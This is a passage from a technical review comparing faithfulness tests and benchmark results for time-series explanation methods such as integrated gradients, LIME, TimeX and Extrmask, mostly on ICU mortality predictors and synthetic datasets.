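divided by its largest possible value. The cubic weight emphasises the first steps, where the ranking should matter most. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17. The perturbation effect size (PES) measures consistency, as the share of records with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. The consistency-magnitude index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of the average DDS and the PES, or zero if they have opposite signs. An explainer that consistently reverses the correct order therefore also gets a high CMI, and a user has to check the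 sign of the DDS to notice.

The CMI was checked on an untrained network, whose explanations should be noise. The highest value was 0.006, compared with 0.45 for a trained network of the same design.

The DDS avoids adding up fluctuations, but it compares net predictions, so opposite contributions can still cancel. In the four-cell example with two steps, the correct ranking gets 0.20 before the division and the wrong one gets 0.37. The wrong ranking scores higher because it places oxygen saturation last. Removing that cell first in the second run raises the predicted risk to 0.88, which the formula treats as evidence that the cell was irrelevant. CPD and DDS therefore fail in different ways, so a result that holds on both is more convincing than a result on either alone.

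Averaged over all conditions, three substitutes worked best: zero, the mean of the series, and a Laplace filter, which replaces each value with the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the value itself. Smoothing methods did badly because they leave the trends in place. But the best substitute varied between networks. For one heart dataset, it was zero for one convolutional network, the preceding stretch of the series for another with nearly the same accuracy, and a mixture of neighbouring values for the LSTM. It even differed between the two classes of an engine dataset.

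Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right substitute depends on what the model has learned to use as well as on what the data look like. They add that even a generative model trained to produce realistic substitutes may therefore give a poor test. This matters for TimeX++, which evaluates its masks on generated records.

They recommend using several substitutes, including the Laplace filter and either zero or the mean, and replacing about 2–5% of the series at a time, which is one or two hours of a 48-hour record. Zero and the mean gave identical scores in many of their tests, presumably because the series had a mean of zero. The MIMIC-III results with zero and with an average show that the two are not interchangeable for ICU patients.

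The method ranks the explainers separately for each substitute, then averages the ranks, weighting each by the square of the highest CMI that any explainer achieved with that substitute. In one example, the best CMI is 0.049 when random noise replaces the values and 0.451 when the mean does, so the noise test gets about 1% of the weight in the final ranking.

This weighting reduces the effect of a bad substitute, but it is partly circular. A substitute gets a large weight if some explainer does well with it, and an explainer is likely to do well if it uses the same value internally. Feature ablation, for example, scores each input by replacing it and recording the change in the prediction, which is almost the same as the first step of the test. Reporting the ranking for each substitute alongside the weighted average would show readers whether the result depends on an explainer and the test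 using the same value.

### Scores for data with known answers

With artificial data, researchers can test an explainer without substituting any values. They know which cells determined the label, so they can check whether the explainer gives those cells high scores.

Let $S$ be the set of truly important cells, and rescale the attributions to lie between 0 and 1. For a threshold $\tau$, let $Q(\tau)$ be the set of cells that score at least $\tau$. Precision is the share of selected cells that are important, and recall is the share of important cells that the explainer selects:

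$$P(\tau) = \frac{|Q(\tau) \cap S|}{|Q(\tau)|}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{|Q(\tau) \cap S|}{|S|}$$

The area under precision (AUP) and the area under recall (AUR) average these over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{AUP} = \int_0^1 P(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad \mathrm{AUR} = \int_0^1 R(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall instead, so the area under it (AUPRC) depends only on the order of the cells. Higher is better for all three metrics.

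AUP and AUR also depend on how the scores are spread. Suppose two important cells score 1.0 and 0.2, and two irrelevant ones score 0.1 and 0. The order is perfect, so AUPRC is 1. AUP is 0.97, but AUR is only 0.60, because the second important cell is missed at every threshold above 0.2. If that cell had scored 0.9, AUR would be 0.95. An explainer can therefore get a lower AUR for correctly showing that one important cell contributed much less than another.

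The three measures can rank explainers differently. On a synthetic dataset with one variable, Zheng and colleagues report a higher AUP for Dynamask, which learns a separate mask for each record, than for integrated gradients (0.878 against 0.816). Integrated gradients scores higher on the other two measures, with an AUR of 0.287 against 0.103 and an AUPRC of 0.576 against 0.442. Papers that report only one or two of the measures can therefore reach different conclusions from the same attributions.

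All three assume that the trained predictor uses exactly the cells in $S$. But the predictor may use other inputs, and Turbé and colleagues point out that it may need only some of the informative cells. Šimić and colleagues add that an explainer should not lose points for correctly identifying the smaller set of inputs the model relies on.

The assumption that a predictor uses only the cells marked as relevant cannot hold for an accurate predictor on Switch-Feature, a widely used dataset. The dataset has three variables over 100 time steps and a hidden state that changes occasionally. The state determines which variable sets the probability of the label at each step, and the official answer marks only that variable. The predictor does not receive the state, so it has to infer it from all three variables at that step and neighbouring ones, including cells that the official answer marks as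 irrelevant.

This may help explain why measures disagree on that dataset. Jang and colleagues report a higher AUR for ContraLSP than for integrated gradients (0.851 versus 0.433), but a lower CPD (0.158 versus 0.196). ContraLSP recovers more of the rule that generated the labels, while the cells that integrated gradients ranks highest have more influence on the network's predictions.

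## Which explainer scores best on a recurrent model of ICU mortality?

The best-scoring explainer depends on the test. In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, removing the cells that integrated gradients ranked highest, one at a time, changed a GRU's mortality predictions far more than removing those that LIME, TimeX or TimeX++ ranked highest. In the same experiment, when a fifth of the record was removed at once, Extrmask, which learns a mask for each patient, had a large lead on most measures, and integrated gradients looked no better than TimeX on one measure.

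### Fourteen explainers on one GRU

The predictor is the single-layer mortality GRU described earlier. Jang and colleagues ran the experiment on five random cross-validation splits and reported means and standard errors. Each explainer ranked the cells of every test patient's record. The cumulative test replaced the top 50 or 100 cells with zero, one at a time. The simultaneous tests replaced the top 20% of cells, about 307, in a single step, except for the sufficiency test, which kept only those cells.

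*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) introduced Extrmask, which trains a mask and a network that supplies replacement values. They are trained to hide as much of the record as possible while keeping the prediction the same. In the table, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are in percentage points.

| Explainer | CPD, 50 removals (higher is better) | CPD, 100 removals (higher is better) | Retained accuracy (lower is better) | Cross-entropy (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
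|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.505 | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.469 | 0.974 | 0.132 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.932 | 0.485 | −8.43 | 23.37 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.189 | 0.974 | 0.374 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.988 | 0.103 | −1.88 | −0.26 |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.974 | 0.117 | 3.81 | −1.70 |
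| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.987 | 0.095 | 1.89 | −0.94 |

Of the other six explainers, augmented occlusion has the highest CPD, 0.120 at 50 removals. It replaces each cell with values from other patients. Dynamask, WinIT, feature occlusion, FIT and ContraLSP range from 0.052 down to 0.013.

Over 50 removals, the changes in the predicted risk of death (half the CPD) add up to 0.171 for integrated gradients and 0.032 for TimeX. The three explainers that average gradients over a range of inputs rank in the top three. DeepLIFT, the other gradient-based explainer, ranks fifth, behind Extrmask. LIME and TimeX are nearly tied, with LIME slightly ahead at 50 removals and TimeX at 100.

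Retained accuracy does not reflect most of these differences. It is 0.974 for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and TimeX, although their CPD scores range from 0.342 to 0.064.

### DeepLIFT's cross-entropy and LIME's sufficiency

DeepLIFT beats integrated gradients on cross-entropy by 0.374 to 0.132, which is hard to reconcile with its other scores. Removing its top 20% of cells leaves the average probability of the predicted outcome unchanged, and 97.4% of patients keep the same predicted outcome. For them, that outcome still has a probability of at least 0.5. Together they can add at most about 0.16 to the cross-entropy, if it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the original outcome. (This limit follows from the score of integrated gradients, which leaves almost the same average probability.)

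The remaining 2.6% of patients would have to account for the other 0.21, which is a loss of about 8 each. At a loss of 8, the model gives a probability of 0.03% to the outcome it originally predicted. Replacing a fifth of the record with zeros would have to turn predictions of survival into near certainty of death, or the reverse, in only these patients. An error in the table or in the calculation seems more likely.

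Earlier results support that suspicion. Enguehard and *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* tested the same explainers on the same task. Both also used a 200-unit GRU and set 20% of the cells to zero, though their data preparation differed slightly.

| Source | Cross-entropy, integrated gradients | Cross-entropy, DeepLIFT | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Sufficiency, LIME |
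|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enguehard | 0.127 | 0.125 | −0.76 | −0.22 |
| *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* | 0.122 | 0.119 | −0.47 | 1.69 |
| Jang and colleagues | 0.132 | 0.374 | 0.40 | −1.88 |

In both earlier papers, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients have almost the same cross-entropy, with integrated gradients slightly ahead.

LIME's lead on sufficiency depends on the convention that lower is better. Given only LIME's top 20% of cells, the GRU is 1.9 percentage points more confident in its prediction than with the full record. Given only the top 20% from integrated gradients, it is 0.4 points less confident, which is closer to the original prediction. The two earlier papers also report the opposite order, and in one of them LIME has the worst sufficiency of all eleven explainers.

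Tied scores could explain why LIME's result is so unstable. Its first 50 removals add 0.071 to CPD, but the next 50 add only 0.016, less than the 0.024 for TimeX++. If LIME gave non-zero scores to relatively few cells, the way the software orders ties would determine most of the 307 cells kept in the sufficiency test.

### Why a learned mask wins the simultaneous tests

Extrmask leads by wide margins on cross-entropy, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its training closely resembles the tests. The mask has to preserve the prediction while hiding most of the record, which is nearly what sufficiency measures. A penalty also pulls the replacement values towards zero, the value the tests use.

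Enguehard also tried a version of Extrmask with the replacement values fixed at zero. Its cross-entropy was 0.305, compared with 0.318 for the full method and at most 0.128 for any earlier explainer. Most of Extrmask's advantage on this measure therefore comes from optimising the mask against the predictor, and learning the replacement values adds little.

It is reasonable for an explainer to optimise what a test measures, but Extrmask also benefits from the sign-aligning bias of these tests. Jang and colleagues conclude that Extrmask and similar methods tend to give zero importance to cells that count against the prediction. Extrmask's sufficiency of −8.43 fits this explanation, since keeping only supporting cells should make the predictor more confident. If the model predicts that a patient will die, the mask could omit an oxygen reading that substantially lowered the predicted risk.

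For integrated gradients, cancellation between supporting and opposing cells can explain the comprehensiveness of only 0.12 points.

ContraLSP, from *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, also learns masks, but it trains the replacement values to resemble dissimilar records and pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. Of the fourteen explainers, it has the best retained accuracy (0.921) and the worst CPD at 50 removals (0.013).

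Part of that contrast may come from how many cells each test removes. Fifty cells are about 3% of the record, while the simultaneous tests remove 20%. ContraLSP's comprehensiveness is 12.69 points, so its CPD over the top 20% must be at least 0.254, yet the first 100 cells contribute only 0.028. Many cells probably share the maximum mask value of 1, so CPD at 50 removals would depend on how the software orders tied cells, not on a ranking from ContraLSP.

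The same problem is less likely to explain Extrmask's lower CPD. Removing the 50 cells it ranks highest adds 0.204 to CPD and removing the next 50 adds 0.077, so its ranking puts influential cells near the top. Its CPD is still well below that of integrated gradients after both 50 and 100 removals.

### What the preservation curves show

Jang and colleagues show CPP, which is measured by removing the lowest-ranked cells, as curves, not in a table. They mask all missing entries and a random 10% of the observed ones, then repeat the test with 20% and 40%. They report that cells that Extrmask and ContraLSP score as unimportant can change the predictions considerably.

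The sufficiency scores support this conclusion. Removing the lowest-ranked 80% of cells one by one produces the same final record as the sufficiency test. The prediction changes at each step must add up to at least the difference between the first and last predictions. Counting both outcomes, the average CPP over those removals is therefore at least 0.169 for Extrmask and 0.142 for ContraLSP.

The corresponding minimum is 0.076 for TimeX, 0.038 for LIME and 0.008 for integrated gradients. The actual totals could be much higher, because upward and downward changes cancel in the final prediction but not in CPP. The minimums therefore confirm a problem with the learned masks, but they do not prove that integrated gradients preserves predictions well.

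Extrmask scores best on sufficiency but poorly on CPP because added confidence improves only the sufficiency score. An auditor who wants to know which inputs can be deleted without changing the model's output should therefore give more weight to CPP.

### Average values and other predictors

Jang and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison with an average in place of zero, and with two other predictors, a transformer and a convolutional neural network (CNN), on the same patients. A CNN applies the same small filters along the whole series. All scores in this table are CPD.

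| Explainer | GRU, zero, 50 removals | GRU, average, 10% of cells | Transformer, zero, 50 removals | CNN, zero, 50 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.250 | 0.109 | 1.173 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.243 | 0.103 | 0.925 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 0.250 | 0.099 | 0.855 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.052 | 0.480 |
| TimeX | 0.064 | Not reported | 0.049 | 0.275 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.329 |
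| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.132 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the CNN's predictions change much more than the other models' do under any of these rankings. The same three gradient-based explainers lead every column, but their advantage over TimeX varies. Integrated gradients scores 5.3 times as high as TimeX on the GRU, 3.4 times as high on the CNN and 2.1 times as high on the transformer.

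The measures also rank the explainers differently on the CNN. Removing 20% of the cells according to ContraLSP leaves only 58.3% of the predicted outcomes unchanged, compared with 90.5% for integrated gradients. Yet ContraLSP has the lowest CPD for the CNN.

These additional tests omit LIME and DeepLIFT. The two earlier papers include both with the average as substitute, but only on simultaneous measures that hardly separate the explainers. Enguehard reports cross-entropy of 0.098 for integrated gradients, 0.097 for DeepLIFT and 0.094 for LIME, with standard deviations of about 0.005. The large CPD gaps between integrated gradients and these two explainers on ICU data therefore come from one predictor and one substitute value.

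TIMING's advantage over integrated gradients is clearest on the CNN, at 0.248, with standard errors of 0.077 and 0.087. On the transformer it leads by only 0.006. On the GRU, Jang and colleagues also tested a simpler version of TIMING that restores random single cells instead of segments. Its best CPD was 0.354, halfway between integrated gradients and TIMING. When the average replaces removed values, the three methods score between 0.172 and 0.177 at 50 removals, so restoring whole segments makes almost no difference in this test.

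### The gap between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients has 2.4 times DeepLIFT's CPD on the GRU. The software may explain this difference, because Jang and colleagues built their code partly on time_interpret, Enguehard's extension of Captum. In Captum, DeepLIFT's rules do not reach the gates inside PyTorch's built-in GRU, so DeepLIFT can end up ranking inputs there just as gradient times input does.

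If the experiment used the built-in layer, the gap mainly measures the benefit of averaging gradients along a path instead of taking them at the patient's record. GradientSHAP also averages gradients, and its score is close to the integrated gradients score. A score for plain gradient times input would help settle the question, but the comparison does not include one.

### The gap between TimeX and TimeX++

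TimeX++ outperforms TimeX in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues, but those tests mainly use a transformer predictor and do not include MIMIC-III. On the mortality GRU, TimeX has more than twice the CPD of TimeX++.

The 50 cells that TimeX++ ranks highest also matter hardly more than the next 50. Removing the first group adds 0.027, and removing the second adds another 0.024. For integrated gradients, the two figures are 0.342 and 0.127. One possible cause of the TimeX++ result is that the conditioner has access to the removed cells, so training may do little to make the mask select the right ones. Poorly chosen settings could also be the cause.

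On the other measures, TimeX has better retained accuracy and cross-entropy, while TimeX++ has better sufficiency and comprehensiveness. TimeX++ also has the higher CPD on the CNN, 0.329 against 0.275, although the difference is only slightly larger than its likely error. The ICU results therefore do not show that TimeX is generally better than TimeX++.

TimeX's worst scores may also reflect which way its highlighted cells push the prediction more than how important those cells are. Removing its top 20% of cells raises the GRU's confidence in its predicted outcome by 1.7 percentage points, and keeping only those cells lowers it by 3.8 points, both the worst results among the fourteen explainers. Most ICU patients survive, and the GRU usually predicts survival. If TimeX tends to select abnormal readings that raise the predicted risk of death, removing them would increase the GRU's confidence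 in survival, and keeping only them would reduce it.

Those readings could be important to the model. CPD counts their effect whatever its direction, and TimeX still scores only 0.064. TimeX's low CPD is therefore better evidence against it than its negative comprehensiveness is.

### LIME keeps up on synthetic data

Jang and colleagues also used two artificial datasets, Switch-Feature (described earlier) and State, each with 800 series for training and 200 for testing. State also has three variables but 200 time steps, and its hidden state determines whether the second or third variable sets the probability of the label. The table gives CPD after removing 10% of the cells, along with precision (AUP) and recall (AUR) against the official answers. Higher is better for all three.

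| Explainer | Switch-Feature CPD | Switch-Feature AUP | Switch-Feature AUR | State CPD | State AUP | State AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.196 | 0.892 | 0.387 | 0.156 | 0.857 | 0.315 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.926 | 0.359 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 | 0.163 | 0.944 | 0.333 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.055 | 0.557 | 0.012 |

On Switch-Feature, TIMING has the highest CPD, at 0.208. Integrated gradients has a CPD of 0.196, almost identical to DeepLIFT's. On State, no explainer has a higher CPD than LIME. The comparison does not include TimeX or TimeX++.

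LIME's precision is also high in the two earlier papers, at 0.93 to 0.95, so its low CPD on the mortality task is unlikely to come from a basic fault in the method. The synthetic records are smaller, with 300 or 600 cells instead of 1,536, and one current value determines the probability of each label. A predictor that learns this rule depends mostly on a few cells at a time, which suits a linear model fitted to limited samples.

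The simple rule may also explain why DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree here but not on the mortality task. When a prediction depends mainly on the current step, long chains of gates contribute less, and averaging gradients along a path should make less difference.

State is an easier test than its description suggests. According to the transition probabilities that Jang and colleagues give, each step after the first has a 90% chance of being in the second state, regardless of the earlier states. An explainer that always marked the third variable would therefore be right about 90% of the time without tracking the state.

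A method can score much lower when other researchers rerun it. Extrmask's recall on State was 0.012, whereas Enguehard reports 0.781 on data generated in much the same way. In his tests, reducing one penalty weight from 1 to 0.1 lowered recall from 0.75 to 0.08, so an unsuitable setting could cause a drop this large.

### What the standard errors leave out

The standard errors measure how much the average scores vary between the five cross-validation splits. For integrated gradients on the GRU, the standard error of CPD at 50 removals is 0.021, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.40. DeepLIFT's interval is 0.11 to 0.17, and TimeX's is 0.04 to 0.08. The splits share patients, so these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, but the gaps between them are still too large to attribute to the choice of split.

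TIMING's lead of 0.024 over integrated gradients is about as large as either method's standard error. Both methods were tested on the same models and patients, so comparing them split by split could reveal a consistent advantage that the separate standard errors don't show. Jang and colleagues do not report the differences for each split.

The standard errors do not account for unsuitable settings or faults in the code, which would affect all five splits. Feature occlusion may be an example. Like feature ablation, it scores cells in nearly the same way that CPD tests them, yet its CPD is only 0.016, less than a twentieth of that of integrated gradients. In both earlier papers, its retained accuracy was within 0.001 of that of integrated gradients, but here it is 0.991, compared with 0.974 for integrated gradients. Occlusion may have used a different substitute value from the test, or something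 may have gone wrong. LIME and TimeX may have low scores for similar reasons.

To check this independently, another team would have to obtain the MIMIC-III data and train new predictors. Jang and colleagues released their other trained models but not those for MIMIC-III, whose data have restricted access. They also warn in their code repository that the training scripts alone may not fully reproduce the published results, because their training environment differed from the released code.

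Jang and colleagues designed both the CPD test and TIMING. Similarly, Enguehard adapted the older tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for the mortality task in the paper that introduced Extrmask, which scores best on both. Integrated gradients comes from neither paper. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, 2026) also reports that integrated gradients can outperform recent methods when adapted to explain changes in predictions over time, but its research team overlaps with Jang's.

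## Do the rankings hold for other models, tasks and datasets?

Integrated gradients scored better than LIME on every clinical predictor in a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in March 2026. In a second 2026 study, its lead over explainers that need training, such as learned masks, depended on the predictor, the substitute value and the dataset. TimeX did better than integrated gradients in its developers' own tests, which measured how well an explainer found a known pattern in the data, not how much the predictor relied on that pattern.

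### Nine comparisons on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues trained three models on each of three prediction tasks: death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). StageNet is a recurrent network, StageAttn adds to it an attention layer that can draw on any time step directly, and the third model is a transformer, which relies on attention throughout. Meng, Trinh and colleagues compared explainers on MIMIC-IV in 2022, but Fan and colleagues list that comparison among those that covered only one task.

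For each of the nine predictor-task pairs, the team explained about 1,000 random samples and computed the combined score described earlier, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The table shows how often each explainer beat a random ranking, LIME and integrated gradients. GIM adjusts gradients to account for attention layers that compensate when part of the network changes. The Chefer method weights a network's attention maps by their gradients, so it applies only to the six pairs whose predictor uses attention.

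| Explainer | Beat the random ranking | Beat LIME | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 0 of 9 |
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The benchmark results support integrated gradients, but not gradient-based explainers as a group. KernelSHAP, which like LIME fits a linear model to each patient, beat DeepLIFT in six of nine pairs.

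If the pairs were independent, an explainer no better than the random ranking would beat it in at least six of the nine pairs about 25% of the time. The counts for LIME and DeepLIFT are therefore weak evidence that these explainers find what the predictor uses. Nine wins out of nine would happen by luck only about 0.2% of the time. Both probabilities are probably higher in practice, because the pairs share tasks and patients. The counts also don't measure the size of each win, although Fan and colleagues report that integrated gradients was only narrowly behind whenever it did not come first.

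The three StageNet pairs are the closest to the mortality GRU. On all three, integrated gradients beat LIME and the random ranking, and it beat DeepLIFT on at least two. DeepLIFT's three losses to the random ranking all involved attention, so it beat that ranking on all three StageNet pairs. The win counts do not break down LIME's losses by predictor.

GIM ranked first on one StageNet task, ahead of integrated gradients. Without attention layers, GIM is practically the same as gradient times input, so averaging gradients along a path does not always help on a recurrent network. The averaging may still explain much of the gap between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on the GRU.

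At least 31% of the 137,778 patients in the mortality task have no ICU stay in the database, since MIMIC-IV contains only 94,458 ICU stays. Instead of the hourly grid, the inputs are diagnosis codes and laboratory results with the time intervals between them, and they include no bedside readings. StageNet's area under the ROC curve for mortality is 0.96, compared with about 0.79 for the GRU of Tonekaboni and colleagues. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes after discharge, which may make deaths easier to predict.

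One of the nine pairs involves a poor model, a transformer that predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, against 59% for StageNet. An explainer can be faithful to a poor model, but a ranking on that model is little evidence of how explainers would rank on the models a hospital would use. The benchmark did not include TimeX or TimeX++.

### Computing costs

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP, or 7.8 seconds per patient, and 64 hours with LIME. They call both methods computationally infeasible for clinical time series. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which implies 41 hours if it took 36% less time, or 47 hours if it ran at 1.36 times the speed. The Chefer method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, taking roughly three hours.

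"Infeasible" is too strong for LIME, because integrated gradients takes about two thirds as long as LIME does. An auditor could also explain the predictions for a random sample of 1,000 patients in about 28 minutes with LIME, or just over two hours with KernelSHAP. The better argument against LIME is that it was slower than integrated gradients in this benchmark and scored worse in every pair.

An explainer like TimeX spends most of its computing time on training, before it produces the first explanation. Queen and colleagues describe its running time as comparable to that of the other explainers they tested, and give an example in which training on movement recordings took 580 seconds. If integrated gradients takes 1.1 seconds per patient, as in the PyHealth benchmark, TimeX would save time after about 530 patients. If a gradient-based explainer takes 0.04 seconds, as TIMING did on the mortality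 GRU, TimeX would save time only after about 14,500 patients. These figures come from different computers and datasets, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Five more predictors on ICU data

Yeo and colleagues used only ICU patients, with 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The data for each stay cover 48 hours and more than 130 variables. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days. Four of the five predictors are transformers, and none is a GRU or an LSTM. The fifth, HyMaTE, combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry a state from step to step much as a recurrent network does.

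The study introduced an explainer, TI-SAE, based on a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to rebuild another network's internal activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary. In TI-SAE, each of the 1,280 entries covers a few variables and up to four time windows. For example, one entry might represent rising creatinine with falling urine output. A second trained network, the selector, chooses the entries that matter for a patient's prediction. As with TimeX, the explanation comes from networks whose weights depend on a training dataset.

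The table compares integrated gradients with the best explainer for each predictor. It reports AOPC for removals of up to half of the record, and higher values are better. TSR is a gradient-based explainer that rescales its scores in two steps, over time and over variables.

| Predictor | Nearest value: integrated gradients | Nearest value: best | Median: integrated gradients | Median: best | Deletion: integrated gradients | Deletion: best |
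|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on binned values | 0.060 | 0.086 (TI-SAE) | 0.100 | 0.100 (integrated gradients) | 0.112 | 0.197 (TI-SAE) |
| Same, pretrained | 0.051 | 0.076 (TI-SAE) | 0.086 | 0.086 (integrated gradients) | 0.061 | 0.071 (TI-SAE) |
| HyMaTE | 0.049 | 0.097 (TI-SAE) | 0.098 | 0.099 (TI-SAE) | 0.066 | 0.143 (attention) |
| BAT | 0.031 | 0.043 (TI-SAE) | 0.069 | 0.071 (TSR) | 0.091 | 0.100 (TSR) |
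| STraTS | 0.067 | 0.071 (TSR) | 0.106 | 0.106 (integrated gradients) | 0.095 | 0.252 (Dynamask) |

Integrated gradients ranked first on three predictors when the test replaced values with the variable's median, and on none otherwise. The median test suits it particularly well because Yeo and colleagues also used the median as its reference input, which they chose because it gave better scores than zero. Integrated gradients therefore measured the effect of moving from the median to the patient's value, and the test moved the value back to the median.

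TI-SAE has a similar advantage because its selector is trained on goals close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Training rewards the selector if the prediction stays the same when only the chosen entries remain, and if the prediction weakens when they are removed. The second reward also counts only changes against the predicted outcome, so TI-SAE may benefit from the same sign-aligning bias as Extrmask.

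Explainers that fit a linear model to each patient gave a more consistent result. TimeSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP for sequences, scored below integrated gradients on all five predictors with all three kinds of removal, by a factor of 1.2 to nearly 7. Part of the gap arises because TimeSHAP scores individual cells only for the time steps and variables it has already found important, so its ranking contains little information about the rest of the record. On MIMIC-IV mortality with the BAT predictor, TimeSHAP was slightly ahead after removal of the top 10% of cells (0.019 against 0.017) but far behind at 50% (0.028 against 0.064).

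A method's ranking can vary greatly between datasets. On the STraTS mortality models, Dynamask's AOPC was about half that of integrated gradients on MIMIC-III (0.033 against 0.064) but more than double on MIMIC-IV (0.204 against 0.093). The six scores that Yeo and colleagues report for Dynamask on STraTS with nearest values average 0.090, but their summary gives 0.034. With the higher figure, Dynamask would replace TSR as the top method on that predictor.

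A small change to a predictor can also change the explainers' ranking. In most transformers, each layer adds its output to its input, but STraTS averages the two. Yeo and colleagues replaced the average with the usual sum and normalisation, retrained the MIMIC-III mortality model, and repeated the test.

| Explainer | Original STraTS | Modified STraTS |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.048 |
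| TSR | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| Attention weights | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| TI-SAE | 0.015 | 0.044 |

Integrated gradients scored more than six times as high as attention weights on one transformer, but almost the same on another transformer of the same size. Knowing that a model is a transformer is therefore not enough to predict which explainer will do best.

An explainer's faithfulness score can change on new patients even when the model predicts equally well. Yeo and colleagues applied a transformer trained on MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onwards. It predicted deaths as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.864 compared with 0.861. The AOPC of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045, while that of attention weights hardly changed (0.100 and 0.097). Each figure comes from 500 patients, and both datasets come from the same hospital. An auditor should therefore repeat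 a faithfulness test on current patients even if the model's accuracy has not fallen.

The study does not test TimeX fairly. TimeX requires a full grid, but most cells in these records are empty. Yeo and colleagues adapted TimeX and TimeX++ by keeping their mask generators and replacing their other encoders with the original predictor. Both then scored close to random, as did an adapted Extrmask, and they left all three out of the comparison because the adaptations did not seem reliable. For TimeX, the adaptation also removed the retrained copy of the predictor, which is central to the method.

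### TimeX's own tests

Queen and colleagues compared TimeX with integrated gradients on four synthetic datasets and one dataset of heart recordings (ECGs), using transformer predictors. In the two SeqComb datasets, each series contains up to two stretches of 10 to 20 steps that rise or fall, and their combination determines the class. FreqShapes uses regular spikes, and LowVar uses a stretch with unusually little variation. The explainer has to find the inserted pattern. Each cell in the table gives the score for integrated gradients first and TimeX second, and higher scores are better.

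| Dataset | AUPRC | Precision (AUP) | Recall (AUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 / 0.832 | 0.691 / 0.722 | 0.598 / 0.638 |
| SeqComb, one variable | 0.576 / 0.712 | 0.816 / 0.941 | 0.287 / 0.338 |
| SeqComb, four variables | 0.330 / 0.688 | 0.748 / 0.833 | 0.258 / 0.387 |
| LowVar | 0.869 / 0.867 | 0.483 / 0.545 | 0.817 / 0.900 |
| ECG | 0.418 / 0.472 | 0.595 / 0.566 | 0.320 / 0.446 |

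TimeX has the best result on eleven of the twelve synthetic scores and two of the three ECG scores. The largest gap is on the four-variable SeqComb dataset. Of the synthetic datasets, this one is the most like a clinical record, because an explainer must find both the right variable and the right time. The standard errors are at most 0.004, so chance differences between test splits cannot explain most of these gaps.

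The official answers favour explanations that cover whole segments. TimeX has a loss that encourages connected explanations, while integrated gradients scores each cell separately. Queen and colleagues show examples in which integrated gradients highlights only one point in a rising or falling stretch, which they consider unreasonable. But they note that the patterns contain redundant information, so an explainer could lose recall by highlighting only the few points that the transformer uses.

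The ECG test has the same problem. It treats the QRS complex, the part of the heartbeat in which the main chambers contract, as the correct answer, and it uses only beats with a conduction fault that cardiologists diagnose from the QRS complex. The result is good evidence that TimeX finds what a cardiologist would look at, but it would be evidence of faithfulness only if the network also relied on the whole complex.

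Queen and colleagues also ran removal tests on recordings of brain activity, human movement and simulated boilers. TimeX matched or beat Dynamask on all three, but the comparison did not include integrated gradients. The tests measured how well the predictor still forecast the true labels, a standard that Jang and colleagues object to.

The type of predictor cannot explain why TimeX wins here and loses on ICU data. Queen and colleagues report that TimeX also leads with CNN and LSTM predictors, but on the ICU mortality task it trailed integrated gradients with both a transformer and a CNN. The ICU comparison used both different data and a different test.

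### LIME and the outlines of birds

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) reports the best recent result for LIME on time series. Its benchmark derives its known answers from the trained model's behaviour, so it avoids the main objection to the TimeX tests.

Each series represents the outline of an artificial bird as the distances from its centre to points along the edge, with up to 1,251 values. To measure the wings' importance, the researchers erase them from the original picture, convert the new outline into a series and run the predictor again. They use the change in its output as the true importance of every point on the wings. The predictor's training data includes birds with missing parts, which is meant to keep the altered series similar to those it was trained on.

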